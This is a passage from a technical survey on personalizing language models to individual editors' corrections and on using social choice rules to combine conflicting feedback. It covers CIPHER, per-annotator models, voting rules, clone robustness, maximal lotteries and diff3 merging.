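The designs so far store an editor's habits as numbers that the editor can't read. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) store them as written descriptions, such as "bullet points" or "informal, with emojis". Their framework, PRELUDE, treats writing assistance as a series of requests. For each one, the assistant guesses the user's preference, writes a text and is penalized for the user's edits, measured by edit distance.

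Their algorithm for this setting, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged:

1. Find the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieve the preference descriptions stored with them.
2. Have the language model merge these into one description.
3. Write the text with that description in the prompt.
4. If the user changes more than a set amount, ask the language model what preference would explain the edits. Otherwise, keep the description already in use.
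5. Store the description with the request.

The researchers tested CIPHER with GPT-4, which also simulated the user. The simulated user had different hidden preferences for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 requests, using the best variant where there were several.

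| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general description, learned from the first edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Past edits shown as examples in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences given to the assistant | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. A single general description of the user's preferences made the summaries worse than no learning, because the user wanted different things from different documents. One model per person can therefore still be too coarse, since an editor who shortens emails may lengthen reports.

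Written descriptions have the advantage that users can read and correct them, but the descriptions may be poor guides to writing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, a 2025 follow-up to this work, reports that on PRELUDE's tasks the quality of the inferred preferences correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting texts.

Simulated users are also easier to please than people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. In the simulation, both learning methods reduced editing after a single correction and then stopped improving. With people, only one method, a running list of inferred preferences, led to less editing by the tenth summary. Only eight people used that method, and they seemed to cut sentences without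 rewording the rest, possibly because they were tired.

The human versions were also much shorter. Summaries revised for children averaged 88 tokens (words or pieces of words) when people edited them and 157 when GPT-4o did. In one case, the model correctly noted that the user had shortened a summary significantly, but its note didn't include either length, and later summaries got no shorter. An edit distance or a target length would have given the model more information than the note did.

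### Predicting individuals in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the 2025 edition of a research competition on learning with disagreements, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025). In the first of its two tasks, systems predicted the distribution of labels that each text received. In the second, they predicted each annotator's label. The results for the second task were as follows, with 0 as a perfect score.

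| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator, on average | Lowest error | Error when always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm ratings | 872 | 37 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 186 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase ratings | 4 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 483 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Predictions were far better for the two datasets with four annotators. The number of labels is only part of the reason, since the leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than guessing the most common label.

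The three best systems overall first predicted each annotator's labels, then derived the distribution from those predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which showed a language model ten of an annotator's past labels and asked for the next one. The winning system, Opt-ICL, combined additional training with as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit in the prompt. Its developers found that these past labels brought large gains and demographic details almost none. Another team did benefit from using nationality and ethnicity, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, also describes the evidence on demographic information as mixed, so past labels seem a safer guide.

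Chen and colleagues trained models to write explanations, not just labels, as a particular annotator would. They first trained a small add-on to a language model, called an adapter, on each annotator's work. They then trained further with DPO on pairs of responses to the same item, with the target annotator's response preferred over another annotator's. The other annotator's response was treated as less typical of the target annotator, not as wrong.

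This is an attractive way to use conflicting corrections. A6's version would be the preferred text when training A6's model and the rejected text when training A2's. Those two pairs would contradict each other in pooled data, but they don't conflict when each trains a separate model. The method also doesn't require assuming that A6's version is better.

When prompted with fifty examples and a written profile, one of the language models tested predicted 55% of the annotators' labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Training an adapter raised this to 64%. Adding a DPO stage left label accuracy about the same but made the explanations easier to recognize as the target annotator's. Another language model still matched a single output to the right annotator only 33% of the time on this task, against 25% by chance, compared with 56% on paraphrases.

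Chen and colleagues also found that separate adapters distinguished the annotators much better than one shared model that received each annotator's number. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had instead found that separate models did worst. But Chen and colleagues had hundreds of examples from each annotator and started from a more capable language model, so each adapter had less to learn. They also measured how recognizable each annotator was. A shared model can predict most labels correctly and still do poorly on that measure.

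In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) report a much larger improvement on the same four annotators. After they added a model that writes each annotator's explanations, F1 for the labels rose from 70.5 to 93.9. This gain is hard to accept because, in at least one version, the explainer's training prompts included the annotator's correct labels. That version scored 92.3, although it had no connection through which training the explainer could improve the classifier.

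### Editors with only a few corrections

Most users correct a model's output only occasionally. Suppose a company wants to predict how often an editor deletes one of two near-synonyms, as in "vital important". Half of its editors are on a team that averages 70%, and half are on a team that averages 30%. Within each team, individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A new editor on the first team has seen five such phrases and deleted a word in one of them.

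The editor's own record gives an estimate of 20%, the team's average 70% and the pooled average 50%. *Shrinkage* combines the first two by pulling the individual's record towards the team's average:

estimate = (*d* + *m*μ) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *d* is the number of deletions, *n* the number of chances and μ the team's average rate. The average counts as much as *m* observations, and *m* is larger when team members are more alike. If their rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, the variance between members is μ(1 − μ)/(*m* + 1). With μ = 0.7 and a variance of 0.01, *m* is 20. The new editor's estimate is (1 + 14)/(5 + 20), or 60%.

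The next table compares the four estimates over many such editors. It gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Estimate | 5 chances | 20 chances | 80 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Team average | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Individual record | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Individual record shrunk towards the team | 8.9 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

With five chances, an editor's own record is hardly better than the pooled average and much worse than the team's. It catches up with the team average at 20 chances. Shrinkage does best throughout, but its estimates are worse for editors who are unlike their colleagues. If the new editor's true rate is 20%, the estimate will still average 60% after five chances and 30% after eighty. At first, the team's corrections outweigh such an editor's own, much as in a majority vote. A real model also has to learn thousands of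 habits at once, and it may take hundreds of texts to get twenty chances to observe one of them.

Reward models can use the same idea. Bose and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give all users a small set of shared scoring functions and each user a list of weights:

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*, *y*)ᵀ*Vw*ᵤ

where *e*(*x*, *y*) represents the request and response as numbers, the columns of *V* are the shared functions and *w*ᵤ says how much each counts for user *u*. Only *w*ᵤ has to be learned for a new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a similar division, with many shared parameters and few personal ones.

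*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, *w*ᵤ = *w̄* + *δ*ᵤ, and penalizes large deviations, which pulls each user's weights towards the shared ones. Unlike LoRe, it allows negative weights, so one user can penalize what another rewards.

On comparisons by 200 people, who made a median of 225 each, the shared part of the model raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. The personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and for new users with only five comparisons, they lowered it by 1.2 points. The method could find strong individual preferences: on artificial users with planted differences, a user's own model was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a shared one. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real users may still have weaker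 preferences, or ones that the method's representation of the text doesn't capture.

This result seems to conflict with the large gains in *Jury Learning*, possibly because some people rate every comment as more toxic than others do. A model can learn this habit from ratings, but the habit cancels out when the same person compares two responses. How much a person edits is a similar habit. A per-editor model could learn from relatively little data that A1 changes more than A7, but still be unable to predict which adjective A1 will delete.

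Training one model per group is a compromise when there is too little data on each editor. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and finds that modeling the clusters works better than using majority labels or one model per annotator. Demographic groups are less uniform than these clusters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people, each of whom rated only five responses. Within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a user with no history, a company can try several ready-made models and keep the one whose output needs the least editing, as in Misra and colleagues' late ensemble.

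### Three forms of pluralism

How a company should use its predictions depends on what it wants the model to represent. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims for models whose users disagree. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer, as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable. A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective on request. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

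Per-editor models are best suited to steering. A writing assistant can give editor A6 "a vitally important role" and editor A2 "a vital role", so neither has to correct wording that the other prefers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classifies personalization as a form of steering.

Separate models can also match a distribution, by picking an editor at random and writing that editor's version. In the running example, this produces "plays a vital role" 20% of the time, as ordinary likelihood training does. But separate models make it easy to change the population by picking some editors more often. They should also produce fewer accidental hybrids, because one editor's habits guide the whole text. Few users would want an assistant whose style changed at random, so picking editors this way is more useful for estimating how a group would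 react to a text than for writing one.

Running all the models is not enough to show the full range. For the running example, they would return nine different sentences, including A3's "social media play" and A7's unchanged source text, because they predict what each editor would write whether or not it is reasonable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system in which another model summarized the answers from models of different communities. The paper instead trains one small model to cover several perspectives on its own. Either approach suits a question about a contested policy, but a short list of alternatives would be more practical for a correction.

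### When everyone needs the same text

A contract, a company policy and a codebase each need one current version, so training a model for each editor only postpones the choice between their edits. Perfect models of the ten editors would reproduce their ten versions, and a majority vote on the predicted edits would again leave "vital important" in the sentence. Gordon and colleagues could combine their jurors' ratings by averaging them, which isn't possible with ten sentences.

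Postponing the choice still has advantages. If a developer combines the corrections before training, the decision becomes part of the model's parameters, and changing it means training again. With per-editor models, the developer can change the jury and compare the results immediately. For example, if a jury of A2, A4 and A6 takes a majority vote on each edit, the result is "Social media plays a vital role in our lives today". If A3 and A5 replace A2 and A4, it becomes "Social media plays a vitally important role in our lives today". The document's owner can see both sentences and which editors caused the difference.

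The same jury can also decide on every text, including those its members never saw, whereas in an ordinary edit log the outcome depends on who happened to receive each output. Predicting each person's judgment before combining them need not reduce accuracy either. In the hate speech comparison, Gordon and colleagues predicted the average rating of 550 comments, each rated by ten people, with an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for a standard classifier. Their model had the advantage of receiving the raters' identities.

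But each juror is a model's prediction of how a person would edit, and that person may disagree with it. Taking the median of many juries reduces the effect of errors about a few jurors, but not of errors about most of them. Chen and colleagues note that storing a separate adapter for each person takes more and more storage as the number of people grows, and they advise using such models only with the annotators' consent. Choosing the jury later also doesn't necessarily tell users whose edits prevailed. If a developer sets the jury once and doesn't disclose it, users know no more than they would after a majority vote. The jury also needs a voting rule, and the same jurors could produce a different sentence under a different rule.

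## Treating the combined text as a collective choice

The choice of voting rule can decide which text wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 23 people who rank three options. These could be editors ranking three versions of a paragraph.

| Number of editors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
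|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives a version two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those editors' second choices, so A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majority preference between each pair of versions. Most editors prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which forms a cycle. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by dropping the smallest majority, A over B, so B wins.

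Each version wins under one of the three rules. These editors' rankings are already complete, so more ranking data from them would not show which rule gives the right answer.

### Why combining edits can be a decision

Halpern and colleagues argue that when people want different things, their judgments of an output can't be treated as imperfect measurements of its true quality. Developers who train on human feedback usually do treat them this way, and combine them to estimate that quality, much like averaging several thermometer readings. But if one editor wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, their disagreement isn't measurement error. A reward model trained on both editors' judgments still gives each text a single score, so training resolves the conflict without anyone deciding how it should be resolved.

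Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule openly, based on properties they can state in advance. One property is anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two editors swap their votes. Another is unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one text to another, so does the group. Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to make them more accurate on factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something. Their paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't test these expectations.

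They also suggest that people could state a preference by writing the response they would like to see, which is what an editor does. Applying the rule then requires inferring from one text how its writer would judge all the others.

### Versions as votes and proposals

Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues (2018) infer people's preferences from distance in *Aggregation over Metric Spaces*. Each person *i* submits an ideal text *v*ᵢ and prefers *x* to *y* if *d*(*v*ᵢ, *x*) < *d*(*v*ᵢ, *y*). The distance *d* must be symmetric, be zero only between identical texts, and satisfy the triangle inequality, as edit distance does. Each ideal text is both a vote and a proposal, so everyone has an equal right to add candidates, unlike in most elections, where someone else draws up the list.

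Bulteau and colleagues study three kinds of winner:

- A *Condorcet winner* is a text that wins a majority contest against every other text. More people are closer to it than to its rival.
- The text with the smallest total distance minimizes Σᵢ *d*(*v*ᵢ, *x*). This is the median text.
- The text with the smallest maximum distance minimizes maxᵢ *d*(*v*ᵢ, *x*), so the least satisfied person is as close to it as possible.

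The last two are the ends of a range of rules that minimize Σᵢ *d*(*v*ᵢ, *x*)ᵖ. The larger *p* is, the more influence a distant person has. Suppose 100 editors want to limit an answer to 100 words and one wants a limit of 300. Minimizing the total distance (*p* = 1) gives the median, 100 words. Minimizing the total squared distance (*p* = 2) gives the average, about 102, and minimizing the maximum distance gives the midpoint between the extremes, 200.

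Bulteau and colleagues' main motivation was the joint writing of laws and constitutions. They treat a document as a sequence of sentences. Inserting or deleting a sentence adds 1 to the distance between versions, while swapping two neighboring sentences adds only 1/*ℓ*², where *ℓ* is the length of the longest version, so content matters more than order. The group first chooses the sentences and then puts them in order. If it wants the text with the smallest total distance to the editors' versions, it chooses each sentence by majority vote and orders them by Kemeny's rule, which picks the order with the smallest total distance to the editors' orders. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) describes this as an old idea whose properties Fishburn examined in 1977.

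The three solutions have the following properties for legislation.

| Property | Condorcet winner | Smallest total distance | Smallest maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winner always exists | no | yes | yes |
| The winner is always unique | no | no | no |
| A version that most people wrote always wins | yes | yes | no |
| The winner still wins if someone switches to it | yes | yes | no |
| Computation can be very slow for long texts | yes | yes | yes |

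These properties don't ensure a good text. If editors always prefer the text closer to their own, "plays a vital role" in the running example wins a majority contest against each of the other eight texts that the editors wrote. But the median text, "plays a vital important role", beats all nine. It beats "plays a vital role" by six editors to three, with A1 equally far from both. Four of those six (A3, A5, A6 and A8) had corrected the phrase that they prefer under this assumption.

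The smallest maximum distance is three words. "Social media has a vital role in our lives today" achieves it and is a good sentence, though nobody wrote it. "Social media playing a vital role in our lives today" also achieves it, but has no main verb.

### How much a minority gets

Suppose an AI model drafts the house rules for an apartment building and ten residents correct them. Eight leave the draft as it is, and two add the same four sentences about wheelchair access. The table shows how the distances change if the final text includes some of these sentences.

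| Sentences included | Total distance | Total of squared distances | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 26 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 74 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 4 |

Minimizing the total distance leaves out all four sentences, minimizing the sum of squared distances includes one, and minimizing the maximum distance includes two. Bulteau and colleagues see minimizing the maximum as protecting minority rights because it doesn't disregard outliers.

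The protection is crude because it is the same whether the minority is two residents in ten or one in a thousand. A single resident who adds forty sentences complaining about a neighbor therefore gets twenty of them into the rules. The rule also doesn't determine which two sentences on wheelchair access to include. If one requires a ramp and another specifies who must build it, including only one may achieve little.

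### Fairness and accuracy

Developers can also use the formula for the smallest total distance to look for the most accurate correction. Bulteau and colleagues explain that a statistician uses such formulas to recover an unknown truth, while they use them to combine opinions.

If the aim is accuracy, a more reliable editor deserves more weight, as in Dawid and Skene's method. If the aim is fairness to editors, the usual starting point is anonymity, which rules out weighting editors by reliability. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether this democratic norm should apply to AI training, where some evaluators have more experience and some copy others.

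The purpose also affects the choice of *p*. The best value for accuracy depends on how errors are distributed, while the best value for fairness depends on how much influence one dissenting person should have.

A developer can test accuracy by comparing the results with trusted corrections. Fairness has no such reference, so the developer can only check whether the rule has the promised properties and whether the people affected accept the outcome. "Plays a vital important role" would be neither a fair compromise nor an accurate correction, because eight of the ten editors wanted the phrase changed.

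### Documents that keep changing

People often continue to revise a shared document after the first vote. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, Finanser and Talmon (2025) study a community that writes a document paragraph by paragraph. At any time, anyone can propose a paragraph, approve or disapprove of an existing one, or withdraw an earlier vote. A program updates the document after each action. The order of the paragraphs doesn't matter.

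A person's satisfaction is the share of their votes that the document matches. The group's welfare is the sum of everyone's satisfaction, so each vote by person *a* has weight 1/*N*ₐ, where *N*ₐ is the number of paragraphs that person voted on. Each paragraph contributes to this sum separately, so a rule maximizes welfare if it includes exactly those paragraphs with more weight for them than against them.

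Finanser and Talmon also want the document to eventually stop changing. They call a rule *stable* if, after any series of actions, some further series could make the document permanent. They prove that no rule can be both stable and always welfare-maximizing, because if everyone turned against a paragraph in a permanent document, a welfare-maximizing rule would have to remove it.

This theorem shows little more than that a rule can't both follow every change of opinion and ignore some. The conflict is milder for a training target because a developer can use the votes as they stand on one day and keep the result until the next round of training.

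As a compromise, Finanser and Talmon define *consensus-conditioned rules*, which score each paragraph and include it if its score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the share of votes in favor. "Harsh" rules stop counting after a fixed number of actions. This makes the document stable, but if the limit is seven, one person can take all seven actions and decide everything. "Smooth" rules demand more agreement as time passes. One such score is

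*x*·e^(−α*t*(1 − *x*))

where *x* is the share of votes in favor, *t* is the number of actions so far and α controls how quickly the rule becomes stricter. With α = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, a paragraph with three votes for it and two against has a score of 0.32 after 16 actions, so it drops out. By then a paragraph needs about 75% approval, and after 150 actions it needs about 96%. A paragraph can therefore disappear even if nobody has changed their vote on it.

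The researchers first compared 54 rules in a simulation with 20 people who acted at random 300 times. Rules that didn't become stricter produced high satisfaction but frequent changes, while harsh rules produced low satisfaction and few changes. Under smooth rules, the document became more stable over time and satisfaction fell. In a second simulation, people had opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. A group with two opposing camps could reach higher satisfaction than one clustered around a single view, but its document was less stable.

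In a third, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 or 40 people writing a climate policy. Larger groups were more satisfied but changed the document more often. In one example with 20 simulated people, a proposal needed approval from 70% of votes cast. A proposal for community gardens passed with 12 votes to 5, and one for gardening workshops passed with only three votes, all in favor. Some of the other rules prevent proposals from passing with so few votes by requiring a minimum number of approvals.

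These simulations show how the rules behave, but not whether people would write a good document with them. All the rules score paragraphs one at a time, so they can include two that contradict each other. Finanser and Talmon suggest that future rules should consider several paragraphs together. An ordinary edit log also lacks most of the votes these rules need. A developer could count keeping a paragraph as approval and deleting it as disapproval, but when an editor adds a paragraph, nobody else has had a chance to judge it.

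### Comparing proposals with the current text

Shapiro and Talmon (2026), in *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces*, give the current text a special role. Their applications include drafting bylaws and amending a constitution. A member whose ideal text is *q* gets the following utility from a proposal *p*, where *s* is the current text:

*u*(*q*, *p*) = *d*(*q*, *s*) − *d*(*q*, *p*)

A member's utility for a proposal is positive if the proposal is closer to the member's ideal than the current text is. The group sets a threshold σ of at least half, which might be one half for ordinary decisions and two thirds for changes to its constitution. With *n* members, a proposal's *generalized median* is the ⌈σ*n*⌉-th largest of their utilities for it. If any proposal has a positive generalized median, the proposal with the highest one replaces the current text.

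This rule compares each proposal only with the current text, so proposals can't form a cycle within a single round of voting. But an adopted proposal becomes the new current text, and a later vote can replace it.

In the running example, suppose the source sentence is the current text and a new version needs the support of six of the ten editors. Four versions then tie, each with a sixth-largest utility of 2 words. They contain "plays a vital role", "plays a vitally important role", "plays a vital and important role" and "plays a vital, important role", and all four are good sentences. But Shapiro and Talmon also allow members to submit texts calculated from the votes. If someone submits the median text, "plays a vital important role", it wins because its sixth-largest utility is 3 words.

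Favoring the current text also makes more sense for bylaws than for AI outputs, because a club's members have usually adopted their existing bylaws, while none of the editors chose the model's first draft. Keeping that draft unless a majority supports a replacement favors the model's wording over any editor's.

### Near-copies of one answer

In preference training, people compare outputs instead of editing them. The number of near-copies of an answer shouldn't decide whether it wins. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant and an Indian one, where 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant. Someone then lists its two floors as separate options. If its supporters divide equally between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices.

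Adding copies of an option can also change the winner under Borda count, which standard reward models approximate. In the earlier example with five editors, "a vitally important role" wins, but adding three copies of it puts "a vital role" first.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a near-copy of a text hardly changes the scores. Formally, for every δ > 0 there must be an ε > 0 such that, if a text is added within distance ε of an existing one, the scores of the two differ by at most δ and no existing text's score changes by more than δ.

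They prove that standard reward training lacks this property, and they propose a weighted version that has it. Each candidate's weight is the share of the space of possible texts that is closer to it than to any other candidate. A comparison between two texts counts in proportion to the product of their weights. A near-copy therefore takes its weight mostly from the original. The proof requires people's preferences to change only gradually as texts move apart. In an experiment with language models as judges, added copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

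Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that these weights can change abruptly and that two very similar items can get very different weights. They want near-copies to have nearly equal weights and a new copy to affect only the weights of items close to it. They construct weights with these properties for points in Euclidean space, but the user still has to choose a suitable distance.

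That choice is difficult for corrections because the ten versions in the running example are near-copies by most measures of meaning, yet the editors disagree about the few words that differ. A developer who gives near-copies less weight may treat this disagreement as repetition.

Each editor's version also counts as a vote for that wording. When two editors write the same sentence, their agreement shows support for it, which duplicate samples from a model would not. A developer should therefore list each distinct sentence once as a candidate but count every editor who wrote it.

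### Choosing by lottery

When majorities form a cycle, as with the 23 editors, any single winner goes against a majority. A *maximal lottery* assigns each text a probability instead. Let *M*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every lottery *q*,

E[*M*(*y*, *z*)] ≥ 0, with *y* drawn from *p* and *z* from *q*

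On average, then, people don't prefer texts from any other lottery to texts from this one. In a cycle of three texts, each text's probability is proportional to the size of the majority between the other two. With the majorities of 1, 3 and 7 votes in the opening example, B gets 64%, A gets 27% and C, the Borda winner, gets 9%.

If one text beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the example with five editors, it picks "a vital role", which is not the Borda winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of a text don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however similar they are.

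*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to a language model. Instead of giving each text a score, a preference model predicts how many people would prefer one text to another. The writing model then competes against versions of itself, and training moves it towards

π\* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a text from π to one from its opponent π′. The resulting model has the best possible result against its toughest opponent. In practice, developers also add a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. Without the penalty, and with a fixed list of texts for one prompt, the solution is a maximal lottery.

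A lottery may suit a chatbot that answers similar questions thousands of times, since each group sometimes gets the answer it prefers. A contract needs one text, so a single draw would decide its wording.

Both methods need comparisons between versions, but a correction compares its version only with the source text. A developer could infer the missing comparisons from the distances between texts, but then "plays a vital important role" beats all nine versions. If that phrase is among the candidates, the maximal lottery selects it with 100% probability.

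### How much a rule can lose

Comparisons show which text people prefer, but little about how strongly. Suppose two editors choose the first of two texts 60% of the time on average. In a Bradley–Terry model, each editor may prefer it slightly, by 0.41 points. Or one may prefer it by 6.9 points while the other prefers the second text by 1.4, an average of about 2.8 points in favor of the first. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two people, the error in the estimated average scores can be arbitrarily large, however many comparisons there are.

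*Distortion* measures how much welfare a rule can lose because of this lack of information. Here, each person's benefit from a text is between 0 and 1, and welfare is the average benefit. A rule's distortion is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare under the rule, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. If the distortion is 5, people may get only a fifth of the welfare the best text would have given them.

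Halpern and colleagues describe bounds for the case where each person prefers text *y* to text *z* with probability σ(η(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))). Here *r*(*y*) is the person's benefit from *y*, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. A higher η means that people more consistently choose the text that benefits them more.

| Rule | Worst-case distortion when η is large |
|---|---|
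| Borda winner | at least about η, at most of the order of η² |
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | at least about η/2 |
| Maximal lottery | at most about η/2 |

Therefore, no rule can have a substantially better worst case than the maximal lottery. When a penalty keeps the model close to the original, Nash learning has a matching guarantee relative to other models that stay at least as close.

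The bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistency contains information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who hesitates between two texts probably doesn't care much which one wins. If everyone always picks their favorite, slight and strong preferences look the same. The bounds describe the worst case, so a maximal lottery won't necessarily do better than Borda count on ordinary data.

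The aim could also be to maximize the product of people's benefits instead of the average. A text worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but a higher product. One comparison per person isn't enough to find the text with the higher product, but Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough under certain assumptions about people's preferences. Edit logs often contain many corrections by the same user, so they may meet this requirement if the company keeps track of who made each one.

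Corrections don't show how strongly each editor prefers a change, and the amount of editing is a poor substitute because it mostly measures effort. An editor who deletes the word "not" may care more about that change than another editor does about rewriting a paragraph.

### Arrow's theorem and other limits

The best-known objection to this approach is Arrow's theorem, from 1951. It concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking. Arrow also required that the group prefer *x* to *y* if everyone does, and that its ranking of *x* and *y* depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these requirements.

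Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual solution is to relax the last condition, so that other options can affect how the group ranks *x* and *y*. The drawback is that a faulty option can then change the ranking of two good ones, as "a vital important role" did in the Borda ranking. Although the theorem rules out a perfect rule, a developer can still limit the damage by choosing a rule that can't be manipulated by adding near-copies.

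The difficulty also shrinks if editors' opinions follow a simple pattern. According to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), taking the median answer to each of several linked questions gives consistent results if an odd number of people can be lined up so that support for each answer only rises or only falls along the line. The eight editors who repaired "vital important" in five ways don't fit this pattern, but editors who differ only in how much they would cut do, because anyone who makes a drastic cut also makes the milder ones.

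A rule may also lose its good properties in training. A Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each text any score never ranks a text above one that everyone prefers to it. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The same weights apply to every comparison, so fitting them to the many comparisons on which people disagree can reverse the ranking of two texts on which everyone agrees.

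Computation is a smaller problem. Finding the text with the smallest total or maximum distance is NP-hard for legislation, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But a developer can use the medoid instead, which is easy to find. Shapiro and Talmon also score only submitted proposals, so the work in each round grows with the square of the number of members. For long documents, the majority vote on sentences is easy to compute, and only ordering the sentences requires an approximate method.

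Using distance in place of preference is harder to defend. Bulteau and colleagues acknowledge that two people with the same ideal text may disagree about every other text, and that a text between two consistent laws may be inconsistent. They suggest measuring differences in meaning, which would help with synonyms. It would not necessarily help with "vital important", because the faulty phrase means much the same as its corrections.

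They also suggest alternating votes with discussion. Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon (2021), in *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation*, analyze a process in which, after each vote, everyone moves a fixed step closer to the winner, the text with the smallest total distance to the group. They prove that the group always reaches consensus. Each person moves a full step closer to the winner, or all the way if less than a step remains, and no rival can gain more than that, so the same text keeps winning. The number of rounds is the distance from the winner to the farthest person, divided by the step length and rounded up. The proof assumes that discussion always brings people closer to the winner, but the editors would probably refuse to move toward a winner like "plays a vital important role".

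## Letting the editors reconcile the text

In a real discussion, editors can reject the version a formula picked and write something else. Suppose an AI model's answer contains the sentence "The museum open at 9". Three editors correct the verb, and a fourth deletes the sentence because the opening hours have changed. A vote on edits and the medoid both keep the corrected sentence. If the fourth editor explains the deletion, another editor can look up the new hours and write "The museum opens at 10". No method that only combines the four versions would produce this sentence, because none of them contains "10".

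In the running example, A1 may have deleted "vital" because the two adjectives repeat each other, or because "vital" exaggerates. In the first case A1 would probably accept "a vital role", and in the second A1 would object to it. A1's version is the same either way, so a program can't determine A1's reason from it, but another editor could ask.

Editors can only discuss a conflict if they know about it. Some programs for combining people's changes report conflicts, while others resolve them silently.

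### Merging two versions with diff3

The standard program for combining two edited copies of a file is diff3, from 1988. Khanna, Kunal and Pierce describe how it works in *A Formal Investigation of Diff3*. Diff3 needs the source text and the two edited versions, and treats each as a list of units, usually lines but possibly words.

1. Match each version with the source text by finding the longest series of units that both contain in the same order.
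2. Divide the texts into chunks. A chunk is stable if both versions match the source text there and unstable otherwise.
3. If only one version changed an unstable chunk, use that change. If both versions changed it differently, report a conflict.

Here is the result for A6 and A10, compared word by word.

| Source text | A6 | A10 | Merged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Social media | Social media | Social media |
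| has been playing | plays | has been playing | plays |
| a | a | a | a |
| vital important | vitally important | vital | conflict |
| role in our lives today | role in our lives today | role in our lives today | role in our lives today |

A6 changed "vital" and A10 deleted "important". Neither word is intact in both versions, so diff3 puts them in the same chunk and reports a conflict instead of producing "a vitally role". According to *Merging From a Common Ancestor* in GNU's diff3 manual, the program can mark such a conflict in the merged file for a person to resolve. If diff3 compared lines, the whole sentence would be one conflict, and the editors would also have to settle the verb, which only A6 had changed.

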